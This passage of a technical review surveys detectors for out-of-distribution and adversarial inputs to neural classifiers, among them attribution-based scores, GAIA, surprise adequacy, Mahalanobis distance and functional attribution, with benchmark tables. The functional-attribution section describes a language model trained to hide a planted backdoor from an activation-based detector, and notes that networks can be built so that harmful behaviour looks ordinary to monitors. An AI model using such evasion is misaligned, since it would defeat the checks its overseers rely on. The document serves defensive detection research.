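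Jha and colleagues also rotated MNIST digits by up to 50 degrees, and both the accuracy and the average ABC score fell as the angle increased. At a referee's request, they compared ABC with Platt scaling on digits rotated by 50 degrees, but they did not compare it with ODIN or the Mahalanobis distance. The referee thought that Platt scaling also gave lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, and could not tell whether ABC did better. The referee added that most people who train a network have held-out data, so ABC's main advantage, not needing such data, matters less often. That advantage still matters to someone who receives only the finished network.

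Jha and colleagues attacked MNIST images with a single gradient-sign step and with PGD. On ImageNet, they added DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the three patches. For every attack, the attacked images tended to have lower scores than the unaltered ones. These results also appear only as plots, without detection or false alarm rates.

Jha and colleagues tried three sources of attributions on the foreign images. Plain gradients did worst, integrated gradients did better, and DeepSHAP, which averages over several baselines, did slightly better still. This suggests that the quality of the attributions matters. In their workshop paper, Jha and colleagues warn that several attribution methods have quirks that hide a feature's effect on the output, and cite Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 comparison. "Sanity checks for saliency maps" reports that some methods still produced much the same picture after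 a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones. Such attributions follow the edges in the image instead of what the network has learned. If ABC used them, it would use its samples to change pixels that may not affect the label, and the score would be too high.

### One changed pixel or a thousand

The algorithm is inconsistent with the experimental results. Since the sampling probabilities add up to 1, each copy changes one feature on average. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and turning one black will rarely change the label. A patch that covers a quarter of the photograph has about 12,500 pixels, so removing one is unlikely to undo the patch's effect. Yet Jha and colleagues report low scores for most patched images.

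If the features change independently and no single feature dominates, the chance that a copy has no changes is about $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Such copies are identical to the original and must keep its label, so the score would average at least about 0.37 even if every possible change flipped the label.

The illustration in the ABC paper uses much larger changes. It shows the photograph of a yawl, with and without the banana patch, after masking the top 0.2% and 4% of attributions, or about 100 and 2,000 pixels at this image size. *Self-Improving Cyber-Physical System*, a conference poster from the same year (Jha, 2019), labels what appear to be the same pictures 0.2% and 0.4%, and presents the detection rates from the workshop's masking method as results for ABC. The experiments may therefore have changed many more features per copy than the algorithm specifies. The paper doesn't link to code that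 would show whether they did.

Using ABC on photographs requires choosing how many features to change in each copy. This choice matters because, in the workshop results, the share of normal photographs that lost their label rose from 18% to 33% between the two levels of masking. Choosing the number of features and a threshold such as 0.85 well requires testing them on normal images. ABC can compute a score from the network alone, but its intended user may not have the data needed to decide which scores are too low.

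### Foreign inputs with stable labels

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses how an engineer who must argue that a vehicle or other machine is safe might use ABC as the basis for a guard, a component that checks the output of a learned sensor. One advantage it lists is that ABC needs no new calibration when developers retrain the network. Another is that users can compare scores between models, because the scores are always shares of sampled copies. It also says that ABC gives a conservative estimate if the attributions are accurate, though the example with a negative weight is an exception.

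A score of 0.9 still doesn't mean that the label has a 90% chance of being right, because the score measures how stable the label is. As with a smoothing certificate, the label can be stable but wrong. Unstable labels can also be right, so both classifiers in the first example above may be right about the cat.

According to the templates, there is some evidence that ABC detects OOD inputs, but it probably would not do so in every application. It might fail if a foreign input lies in a stable region or receives the same label as the baseline.

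The classifier with weights (6, 1, 1, 1) illustrates the first case. Its ABC score on (1, 1, 1, 1) was 1/3. On (10, 10, 10, 10) the sum is 90, and removing the first feature still leaves 30, far above the threshold of 4. The score therefore rises to 1, even though the input is further from familiar inputs. As in Hein and colleagues' argument about ReLU networks, the gap between the logits grows with the input. Once the gap is large enough, replacing any single feature doesn't change the prediction.

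The second case arises because every replacement moves an image toward black. Suppose a digit classifier labels an all-black image "1". If it also labels a picture of a trouser leg "1", blackening pixels is unlikely to change the label, so ABC returns a high score. That score reflects the baseline more than the picture. For these reasons, according to the templates, a system would probably need a separate check on whether its surroundings are the kind it was built for.

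Jha and colleagues expected foreign inputs to be unstable because they thought wrong decisions often depend on a few features with high attributions. This assumption makes sense for a patch, which an attacker designs to dominate the image. It is much less certain for a photograph of a new class, where the evidence for the wrong label may be spread over many features, as in the classifier with weights (3, 2, 2, 2).

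### Reading the attributions directly

ABC uses attributions only to choose its samples. Other detectors use the attributions, or the gradients they are computed from, directly as evidence. ML-LOO, a 2019 detector of adversarial inputs, removes one feature at a time, records how much the output for the predicted class falls, and measures how widely these values are spread. The sum falls by 6, 1, 1 and 1 in the first example classifier and by 3, 2, 2 and 2 in the second. The first set is more spread out, so ML-LOO would rate the first answer as more suspicious, as ABC did. ML-LOO uses the size of each fall, while ABC records only whether the label changed.

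*GAIA* (2023) applies the idea to OOD inputs. It starts from the observation that attribution maps tend to pick out the object in familiar images but are often a meaningless scatter for OOD ones. Its detector computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each unit in the network's inner layers and checks those gradients for abnormal patterns, without drawing the maps.

One version, GAIA-Z, counts gradients that are exactly zero. A familiar image produces many of them, and a foreign image produces far fewer. An inner layer consists of many channels, each a grid of units. GAIA-Z computes the share of non-zero gradients in each channel, squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root to get a score, which is higher for more foreign inputs. Suppose a network has two channels of four units. If a familiar image has one non-zero gradient in each channel, its score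 is $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2}$, or 0.35. If a foreign image has three in each, its score is 1.06.

The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each channel, which tends to be more extreme for foreign images. It considers all the classes instead of only the predicted one, and divides the average in each inner channel by the square root of a similar average at the last layer.

The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent and averaged over the foreign datasets. FPR95 here is the share of foreign images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. ASH is a detector that alters the network's internal activations.

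| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.6 / 89.5 | 82.8 / 74.3 | 77.0 / 79.3 |
| ODIN | 41.1 / 92.6 | 82.6 / 72.7 | 73.0 / 82.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 29.0 / 90.7 | 81.3 / 76.2 | 81.7 / 62.0 |
| ASH | 26.4 / 94.4 | 80.7 / 77.2 | 32.2 / 93.4 |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3 / 99.3 | 29.1 / 94.9 | 52.9 / 86.9 |
| GAIA-A | 12.7 / 97.5 | 69.0 / 86.4 | 37.4 / 91.9 |

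These are large improvements on CIFAR, and neither version needs training data or examples of out-of-distribution images. But the version that is better on CIFAR is the worse of the two on ImageNet, so a user has to know in advance which one suits the network. The user also has to choose the layers. *GAIA* describes the method as free of hyperparameters, but its ImageNet results use only the last of four blocks of layers, which worked best. Using all four blocks raises the FPR95 of GAIA-A from 37.4% to 42.4%.

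The gains shrink or vanish when the foreign images look like the training data. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z wrongly accepted 87.1% of Tiny ImageNet images, while softmax confidence accepted 76.9%. GAIA-Z also had a lower AUROC. The other foreign sets in the CIFAR tests were all far-OOD (house numbers, scenes and textures), and the tests did not include the hard pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. GAIA also does worse on vision transformers, and researchers rarely apply existing attribution methods to them.

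*GAIA* explains theoretically why fewer zero gradients mean a messier attribution map, because a unit whose gradient is zero throughout the analysis must have zero attribution. It does not explain why a foreign image should produce fewer zero gradients. The evidence for that is empirical, as it was for PRO's claim that scores fall further around foreign images.

A related test uses gradients with respect to the network's weights. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) ask how much a network would have to change to accommodate an input. They label the input as belonging to every class at once, which never happens in training, and call this a confounding label. They then compute the loss for this label, take its gradient with respect to each layer's weights, and record the squared length of each gradient. They hypothesize that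 less familiar inputs require larger changes, so a classifier of handwritten digits should have larger gradients for an image of a dog than for a digit missing from its training data.

At the last layer, the gradient of the loss for class $i$ with logit $f_i$ is proportional to $(\sigma(f_i) - 1)\,z$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ is the vector of features entering the layer. For a confident answer, the factor $\sigma(f_i) - 1$ is close to 0 for the predicted class and close to −1 for all the others, so the squared length of the gradient depends mostly on the size of $z$. At this layer, at least, the test largely measures how strongly the input activates the features.

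The table shows AUROC in percent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Abnormal inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Confounding label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 51.2 | 99.95 | 93.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53.4 | 92.8 | 97.1 |
| PGD | 50.0 | 76.0 | 95.8 |
| SVHN | 88.3 | 97.1 | 99.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 90.1 | 99.7 | 96.9 |

Lee and colleagues say that their method needs no hyperparameter tuning, but it needs labelled examples of the kind of input it must detect, which is more demanding. A small second network turns the squared lengths into a detection score. They train it on the gradients of both normal and abnormal images, with 40% of the images for training, 40% for validation and 20% for the test. The softmax baseline uses no such examples, so the comparison is unfair, as it is for ODIN, which is tuned on each foreign dataset.

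A test in *GAIA* suggests how much this matters. The paper evaluated an earlier gradient method by Lee and AlRegib on ImageNet, using random noise in place of the abnormal examples. The method's average AUROC was 78.3%, slightly below the 79.3% of softmax confidence on the same network and datasets.

Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) add corrupted images to the tests in a longer version of the work, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*. They report improvements in AUROC over earlier methods of up to 2.7% for OOD inputs, 19.8% for adversarial inputs and 35.6% for corrupted inputs.

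*CausAdv* (2024) analyzes the filters in a convolutional network instead of pixels. It computes a value called counterfactual information for each filter and flags an input if these values have an unusual distribution. It reports detecting every ImageNet image attacked with the basic iterative method, a multi-step gradient-sign attack. The framework has several detection strategies, so one may detect an attack that another misses. Because a defender doesn't know in advance which attack will come, this helps only if the strategies can run together without their false alarms adding up.

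All of these detectors rely on gradients or attributions that an attacker can also compute. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that others have changed an image's attributions without changing its label, but argue that deceiving a network and its confidence score together is harder than deceiving the network alone.

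## Surprise as distance from the training data

Besides examining the classifier's output and how it changes, a detector can compare the input with the training data. This approach treats an input as trustworthy if it resembles the training data or if the network responds to both similarly. Surprise measures the lack of this resemblance. Distance grows as an input moves away from the training data, but Hein and colleagues showed that softmax confidence may rise too.

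### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs instead of their labels. It assigns every input $x$ a probability density $p(x)$, and training raises the density of the training images. The surprise of an input is its negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$. In 1994, Bishop proposed screening a classifier's inputs with such a model, so that the classifier would make no prediction when the density was too low.

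Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. Their main model was Glow, which uses an invertible function $f$ to turn an image into a list of numbers $z$ and assumes that these numbers follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

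where the second term, the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The table gives the average surprise in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image.

| Glow trained on | Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |

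The house numbers were less surprising than the CIFAR-10 training images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so the gap between house numbers and new CIFAR photographs is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would reject the photographs first. PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, had the same problem, as did the variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code. But Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

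Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be, but the volume term more than made up the difference. However, house numbers still received higher likelihoods when they trained a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image. They analyzed that version and traced the gap to the variance of the data and the curvature of the model. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the failure is particularly common when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training data.

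A one-pixel model shows how this can happen. Suppose the training values vary around grey with a standard deviation of 1, and a Gaussian model fits them perfectly. Their average surprise is 1.42 in natural-logarithm units. Foreign values with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have an average surprise of only 1.04, because they stay closer to the peak of the density. If the model is fitted to the narrower values instead, the foreign values are the more surprising ones, with an average of 2.23 compared with 0.73 for the training values.

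### Typicality

The model in this example would almost never generate an image with so little variation, even though such an image has a high density. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that the same mismatch explains why real models fail. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated images that looked like house numbers, even though it assigned them higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images.

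Suppose images with $d = 3{,}072$ values follow a Gaussian distribution centred on a plain grey image $\mu$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each value. The log-density is a constant minus $\tfrac12\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2$, so the grey image has the highest density. A random image from this distribution differs from grey in every value. The squared differences average 1 each and add up to about 3,072, so the image lies about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55.4, away from grey. About 95% of random images lie between 54.0 and 56.8 away.

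The density of the grey image is about $e^{1536}$, or $10^{667}$, times that of a typical image, but samples from the distribution are practically never close to grey. This is because density is probability per unit of volume, and nearly all the volume is far from the centre. A thin shell around the centre has $2^{3071}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at half the distance.

The typical set consists of inputs whose surprise is close to the average surprise, or entropy, $H$. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore flag a batch of $M$ inputs if its average surprise is too high or too low:

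$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; H\right|$$

They estimate $H$ as the average surprise of the training images. They then draw many batches of the same size from held-out normal images and set the threshold so that 99% of them fall below it. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the average deviation from the training images is about 0.08 bits per dimension for new photographs and 1.00 for house numbers.

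The table shows the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged. The test flagged at most 2% of normal batches with Glow and 5% with PixelCNN.

| Model and training data | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
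| Glow, FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The test works well on batches of 10 or more, but a classifier often has to decide about one image at a time. Batches also help only when most of their images are out-of-distribution, because one selfie among 24 photographs of food would barely change the average.

These results do not establish that typicality is the right explanation. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average likelihood did about as well, flagging 44% of pairs of house numbers and all the larger batches. The benefit came from treating unusually high likelihood as suspicious, as well as unusually low likelihood. A test based more directly on the Gaussian picture, which checked whether Glow's numbers $z$ lay about $\sqrt d$ from the centre, did much worse. On the FashionMNIST model, it flagged none of the MNIST batches.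 Choi and colleagues, who devised the original version of that test, point out that $z$ need not follow a Gaussian distribution. They also considered typicality as an explanation and concluded that it was not a crucial factor.

A likelihood test cannot detect out-of-distribution images if they have the same likelihoods as in-distribution images. This happened with PixelCNN on notMNIST, and with Glow trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA) and tested on CIFAR images. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

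### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how surprising a classifier's response to an input is, rather than how surprising the pixels are. Kim, Feldt and Yoo designed it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) for software testers, who need test inputs that differ from the training data but are still relevant to the task. It uses the activation trace $\alpha(x)$, the list of values that a chosen set of neurons produces for input $x$. The measure compares this trace with those of training images that received the same label, because an image may be typical of the training set as a whole but unusual for a cat.

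Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates a density from the training traces by placing a small Gaussian bump $K_H$ on each of them and averaging the bumps:

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} K_H\big(\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of training images with the same label, and the bandwidth $H$ sets the width of the bumps. Suppose the trace is the value of a single neuron, three training images of cats have traces of 1, 2 and 3, and each bump has a standard deviation of 1. A new input with a trace of 2 has a density of 0.294 and an LSA of 1.22. An input with a trace of 6 has a density of 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.49.

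Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs no density. It finds the nearest training trace with the same label, $\alpha(x_a)$, and then the trace nearest to $\alpha(x_a)$ that has any other label, $\alpha(x_b)$:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\lVert\alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b)\rVert}$$

Suppose each trace covers two neurons, two cats in the training data have the traces (1, 1) and (2, 1), and a dog has the trace (6, 4). A new input labelled "cat" has the trace (2, 3). Its nearest cat is (2, 1), at a distance of 2, and that cat is 5 away from the dog, so the DSA is 2/5, or 0.4. If the input's trace were (2, 7) instead, it would be 6 away from the same cat, and the DSA would be 6/5, or 1.2.

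Kim and colleagues say this ratio gives a sense of how close an input is to the boundary between classes, but it doesn't depend on the direction the input lies in. Inputs at (2, −1) and (2, 3) both have a DSA of 0.4, although the first is 6.4 away from the dog and the second is only 4.1 away.

To test whether surprise can reveal attacks, Kim and colleagues applied five attacks to the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using the traces of all neurons, DSA had an AUROC of at least 97% for every attack on MNIST. Detection was harder on CIFAR-10 and depended heavily on the layer used. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC, in percent, among the 11 layers for CIFAR-10. BIM, the basic iterative method, is a gradient-sign attack that takes many small steps. By the usual convention, BIM-A stops once the predicted label changes and BIM-B continues.

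| Attack | DSA, all neurons | DSA, single layers | LSA, single layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 76.8 | 65.0–83.3 | 59.3–93.3 |
| BIM-A | 72.9 | 62.3–71.4 | 51.9–62.7 |
| BIM-B | 71.7 | 61.6–90.5 | 63.3–99.8 |
| JSMA | 89.0 | 73.9–90.5 | 67.0–83.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.8 | 79.1–94.5 | 56.2–80.4 |

No single layer was best for every attack, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose the best layer. LSA detected the one-step attack best at an early layer, with an AUROC of 93.3%, and BIM-B best at a late layer, with 99.8%. At that late layer, its AUROC for the one-step attack was 63.5%. On the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, LSA had an AUROC of only 38% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, because the altered digits were less surprising than the originals.

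In the late layers, LSA separated BIM-B almost perfectly but was close to chance on BIM-A. If BIM-A stops at the first wrong label, its images have moved only a short way into the wrong class and may still look ordinary there. Region voting worked best on attacks of that kind, so each method may detect attacks that the other misses.

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each attack, using 1,000 normal and 1,000 attacked images. This helped their single-score detectors less than it would help a detector that combines several scores, because a logistic regression on one score can only keep the order of the inputs or reverse it.

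### Training runs and computing time

Training the same network twice produces different activation traces, because the starting weights and parts of training are random. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained one MNIST network 100 times and tested surprise adequacy on each copy. For digits altered by one gradient-sign step, DSA averaged an AUROC of 0.971, and its best and worst copies differed by 0.023. LSA averaged 0.924 and ranged from 0.882 to 0.963. On digits with realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast, DSA averaged 0.835 and LSA 0.779, with smaller differences between copies.

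A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore test the detector again, especially if it uses LSA. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA over several independently trained networks, which multiplies the computation required. The bandwidth also affected the average AUROC and its spread, although the standard rule for choosing it worked well here. Their experiments used only one small dataset, so the spread could differ on others.

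DSA is also slow, because it compares each new input with every training trace. The original program took 4 minutes and 44 seconds to score 10,000 MNIST images on a laptop. Weiss and colleagues cut this to 13 seconds with more efficient code.

They also tried three ways of discarding training traces:

- keeping a random sample
- keeping the least surprising traces, in order to remove outliers that could make a foreign input look familiar
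- removing near-duplicates

DSA lost less than one percentage point of AUROC on the attacked digits when it used a random third of the traces. Random sampling was also slightly better than the more elaborate methods on the corrupted digits.

### Mahalanobis distance

A detector can avoid storing the traces if it summarises each class by a mean and a spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, do this with Gaussian distributions. (They are a different group from the one that used confounding labels.) Let $f(x)$ be the features that enter the last layer, $\mu_c$ their mean over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The score is

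$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a higher score means a more familiar input. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in its direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second.

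Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by a link to softmax. Expanding half of the class score gives

$$-\tfrac12(f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c) = -\tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in $f$, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Other distributions can lead to the same classifier, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian features, and Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features might be Gaussian. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax.

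The cancelled term explains why the distance can detect inputs that softmax confidence misses. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on a single feature, with variance 1 within each class. An input at 1 is exactly at a class mean, and it has a softmax confidence of 88% and a Mahalanobis score of 0, the highest possible. An input at 10 has a confidence of almost exactly 100%, but its score is −81.

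Two additions improve the Mahalanobis detector. One changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, as ODIN does for softmax confidence. The other computes a score at several layers and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights fitted by logistic regression. Lee and colleagues tested these on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution data and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. Softmax confidence flagged 32% of the SVHN images, the plain Mahalanobis score 55% and ODIN 87%. The pixel change raised the Mahalanobis result to 92%, and using several layers as well raised it to 96%.

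The additions require tuning, for which Lee and colleagues used 1,000 normal images and 1,000 from the foreign dataset they were going to test. Since real systems may not have such examples, they also tuned the detector on normal images and copies of them altered by one gradient-sign step. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet, first with tuning on the foreign dataset and then on the altered images.

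| Trained on | Foreign images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 → 86.5 | 99.1 → 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.0 | 94.0 → 93.9 | 99.5 → 99.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 → 72.0 | 98.4 → 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 → 83.6 | 98.2 → 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 75.8 | 85.6 → 81.9 | 98.2 → 82.3 |

The Mahalanobis detector was still the best of the three without foreign examples, but for the CIFAR-100 network much of its lead disappeared.

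Lee and colleagues compared the same score on adversarial inputs with two earlier detectors that also use a network's inner layers. One combines a kernel density, as in LSA, with softmax confidence. The other, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses the distances to neighbouring images to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around an input. The table shows AUROC in percent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Where there are two numbers, the first is for a detector trained on the attack it is tested on, and the second is for one trained only on the one-step attack.

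| Detector | Gradient sign, one step | Gradient sign, many steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and softmax | 81.2 | 82.3 → 16.2 | 81.1 → 76.8 | 55.9 → 56.3 |
| LID | 99.7 | 96.3 → 95.4 | 88.5 → 71.9 | 82.2 → 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.9 | 99.6 → 98.9 | 91.6 → 78.1 | 95.8 → 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector transferred well to the Carlini–Wagner attack and less well to DeepFool. The kernel-density detector failed badly when tested on the many-step version of the attack it was trained on, ranking most attacked images as more trustworthy than normal ones.

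The detector is "unified" in that it uses one formula for both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, but the main results come from copies tuned separately for each kind. The results from tuning on the one-step attack are closer to what a single detector could achieve against both.

The method did much worse on OpenOOD. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) lists results in which it trailed softmax confidence on near-OOD and far-OOD images for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 58.7%, compared with 80.3% for softmax. OpenOOD uses separate images for tuning and excludes image sets with obvious artefacts, and both probably contributed to the drop. Lee and colleagues had found that early layers often worked better than the last one on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, so their detector may have relied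 partly on how the images looked rather than what they showed.

The distance remains in use as a component of other detectors, including the context monitor described in the next section.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector drops the Gaussian assumption and measures the distance from an input's features to those of the closest training images. A class can then have any shape, including several separate clusters, whereas a Mahalanobis detector would assign the lowest distance to the empty space between two clusters. However, a nearest-neighbour detector must store training features and search them for every input. Its results also depend on how many training features it stores, as CORE's test with 1% of the ImageNet training data showed.

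The neighbours' labels can also help detect unusual inputs. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours belong to each class at every layer of the network, and compares these counts with the usual ones for images that received the same label. Suppose images labelled "cat" normally have six cats and four dogs among their ten nearest neighbours at an early layer. An input labelled "cat" with one cat and nine dogs is suspicious, and may be an altered image of a dog.

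The detector converts each layer's result to a p-value, the probability that a normal input would have counts at least as unusual. The p-values put the layers on a common scale, so the detector can combine them without weights learned from examples of attacks. Raghuram and colleagues criticise detectors like the Mahalanobis detector for needing such examples, because detectors that learn from known attacks often generalise poorly to others.

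### Functional attribution

The tests described above that look inside the network all compare activations. Attackers can craft inputs, and dishonest developers can train networks, so that harmful behaviour produces ordinary-looking activations. Keenan and colleagues therefore compare how the network's predictions for different inputs change when its weights change. If the network relies on the same wing-recognising part to classify two photographs of airplanes, damage to that part should harm both predictions. If it labels another image "airplane" for some other reason, the damage should affect that prediction differently.

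The method needs the trained weights $w^*$ and a set of trusted inputs, on which the network is known to work normally:

1. Record the label that the network gives to each trusted input and each new input.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, again and again, while keeping them close to $w^*$.
3. After each change, compute every input's loss, the negative log-probability of its recorded label.
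4. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, over all the changes.
5. Combine the correlations into one score, for example by averaging them. A low score marks the input as anomalous.

The second step uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk with the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

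Here $L_B$ is the total loss on a random batch of $m$ normal examples out of $n$, and its gradient keeps the network working on normal inputs. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise, $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss restricts the walk.

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 at four sets of weights. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 at the same weights has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0.

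For small changes, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\ell(z),\,\ell(x)\big] \approx \nabla_w\ell(z)^\top\,\Sigma_w\,\nabla_w\ell(x)$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the sampled weights. The score therefore depends on whether the two gradients point in similar directions. The confounding-label detector also computed gradients with respect to the weights, but used only their lengths.

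Keenan and colleagues designed the method mainly to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants during training and later activates with a trigger. They theorize that a backdoor has to use weights that barely affect normal inputs, because otherwise it would reduce the network's accuracy on those inputs and be noticed. In one test, they trained a language model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. That detector's AUROC was 0.66, while functional attribution reached 1.00. The theory doesn't directly cover adversarial or OOD inputs, because nobody has planted a separate mechanism for them, and Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on these inputs as preliminary.

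The experiments on adversarial inputs used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the same settings as the backdoor experiments. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and Square is a gradient-free attack.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square | 0.888 |
| Gradient sign, one step | 0.880 |

Unlike most of the detectors above, this one had no examples of the attacks for tuning. The strongest attacks were also the easiest to detect. However, all four results come from an offline version, which needs all the test inputs at once. It correlates the new inputs with each other and with the trusted ones, arranges all the inputs on a map, and scores each by its distance there to the nearest trusted inputs. Attacked images may produce similar responses and form a group, so this version probably benefits from having many of them. A system that must answer one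 request at a time can't use this version. It could use the online version, but Keenan and colleagues give no results for that version on these attacks.

They tested both versions on OpenOOD with two changes. They measured how much the whole softmax output moved instead of the loss for one label, since out-of-distribution inputs often have spread-out probabilities. For the online version, they also replaced the ordinary correlation with one that falls when two inputs' values differ in size or spread. The table gives AUROC in percent.

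| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |

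The online version was competitive, but it did worse than nearest neighbours in every column and worse than softmax confidence in three of the four. The offline version had the best results on far-OOD images but did worse than softmax on near-OOD ones.

Functional attribution also takes much more computation. With 2,000 changes to the weights, it took about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100 GPU. For a language model with two billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per input with only 1,000 changes, while detectors that read the same model's activations took about 0.1 seconds. In a backdoor test on images, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000, which would cut the time per image to about 0.015 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector first and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. An anomaly with ordinary-looking activations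 could then pass the first detector and never reach the second, unless the first detector's threshold is low enough to flag many normal inputs as well.

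## Surprise as a failed prediction from context

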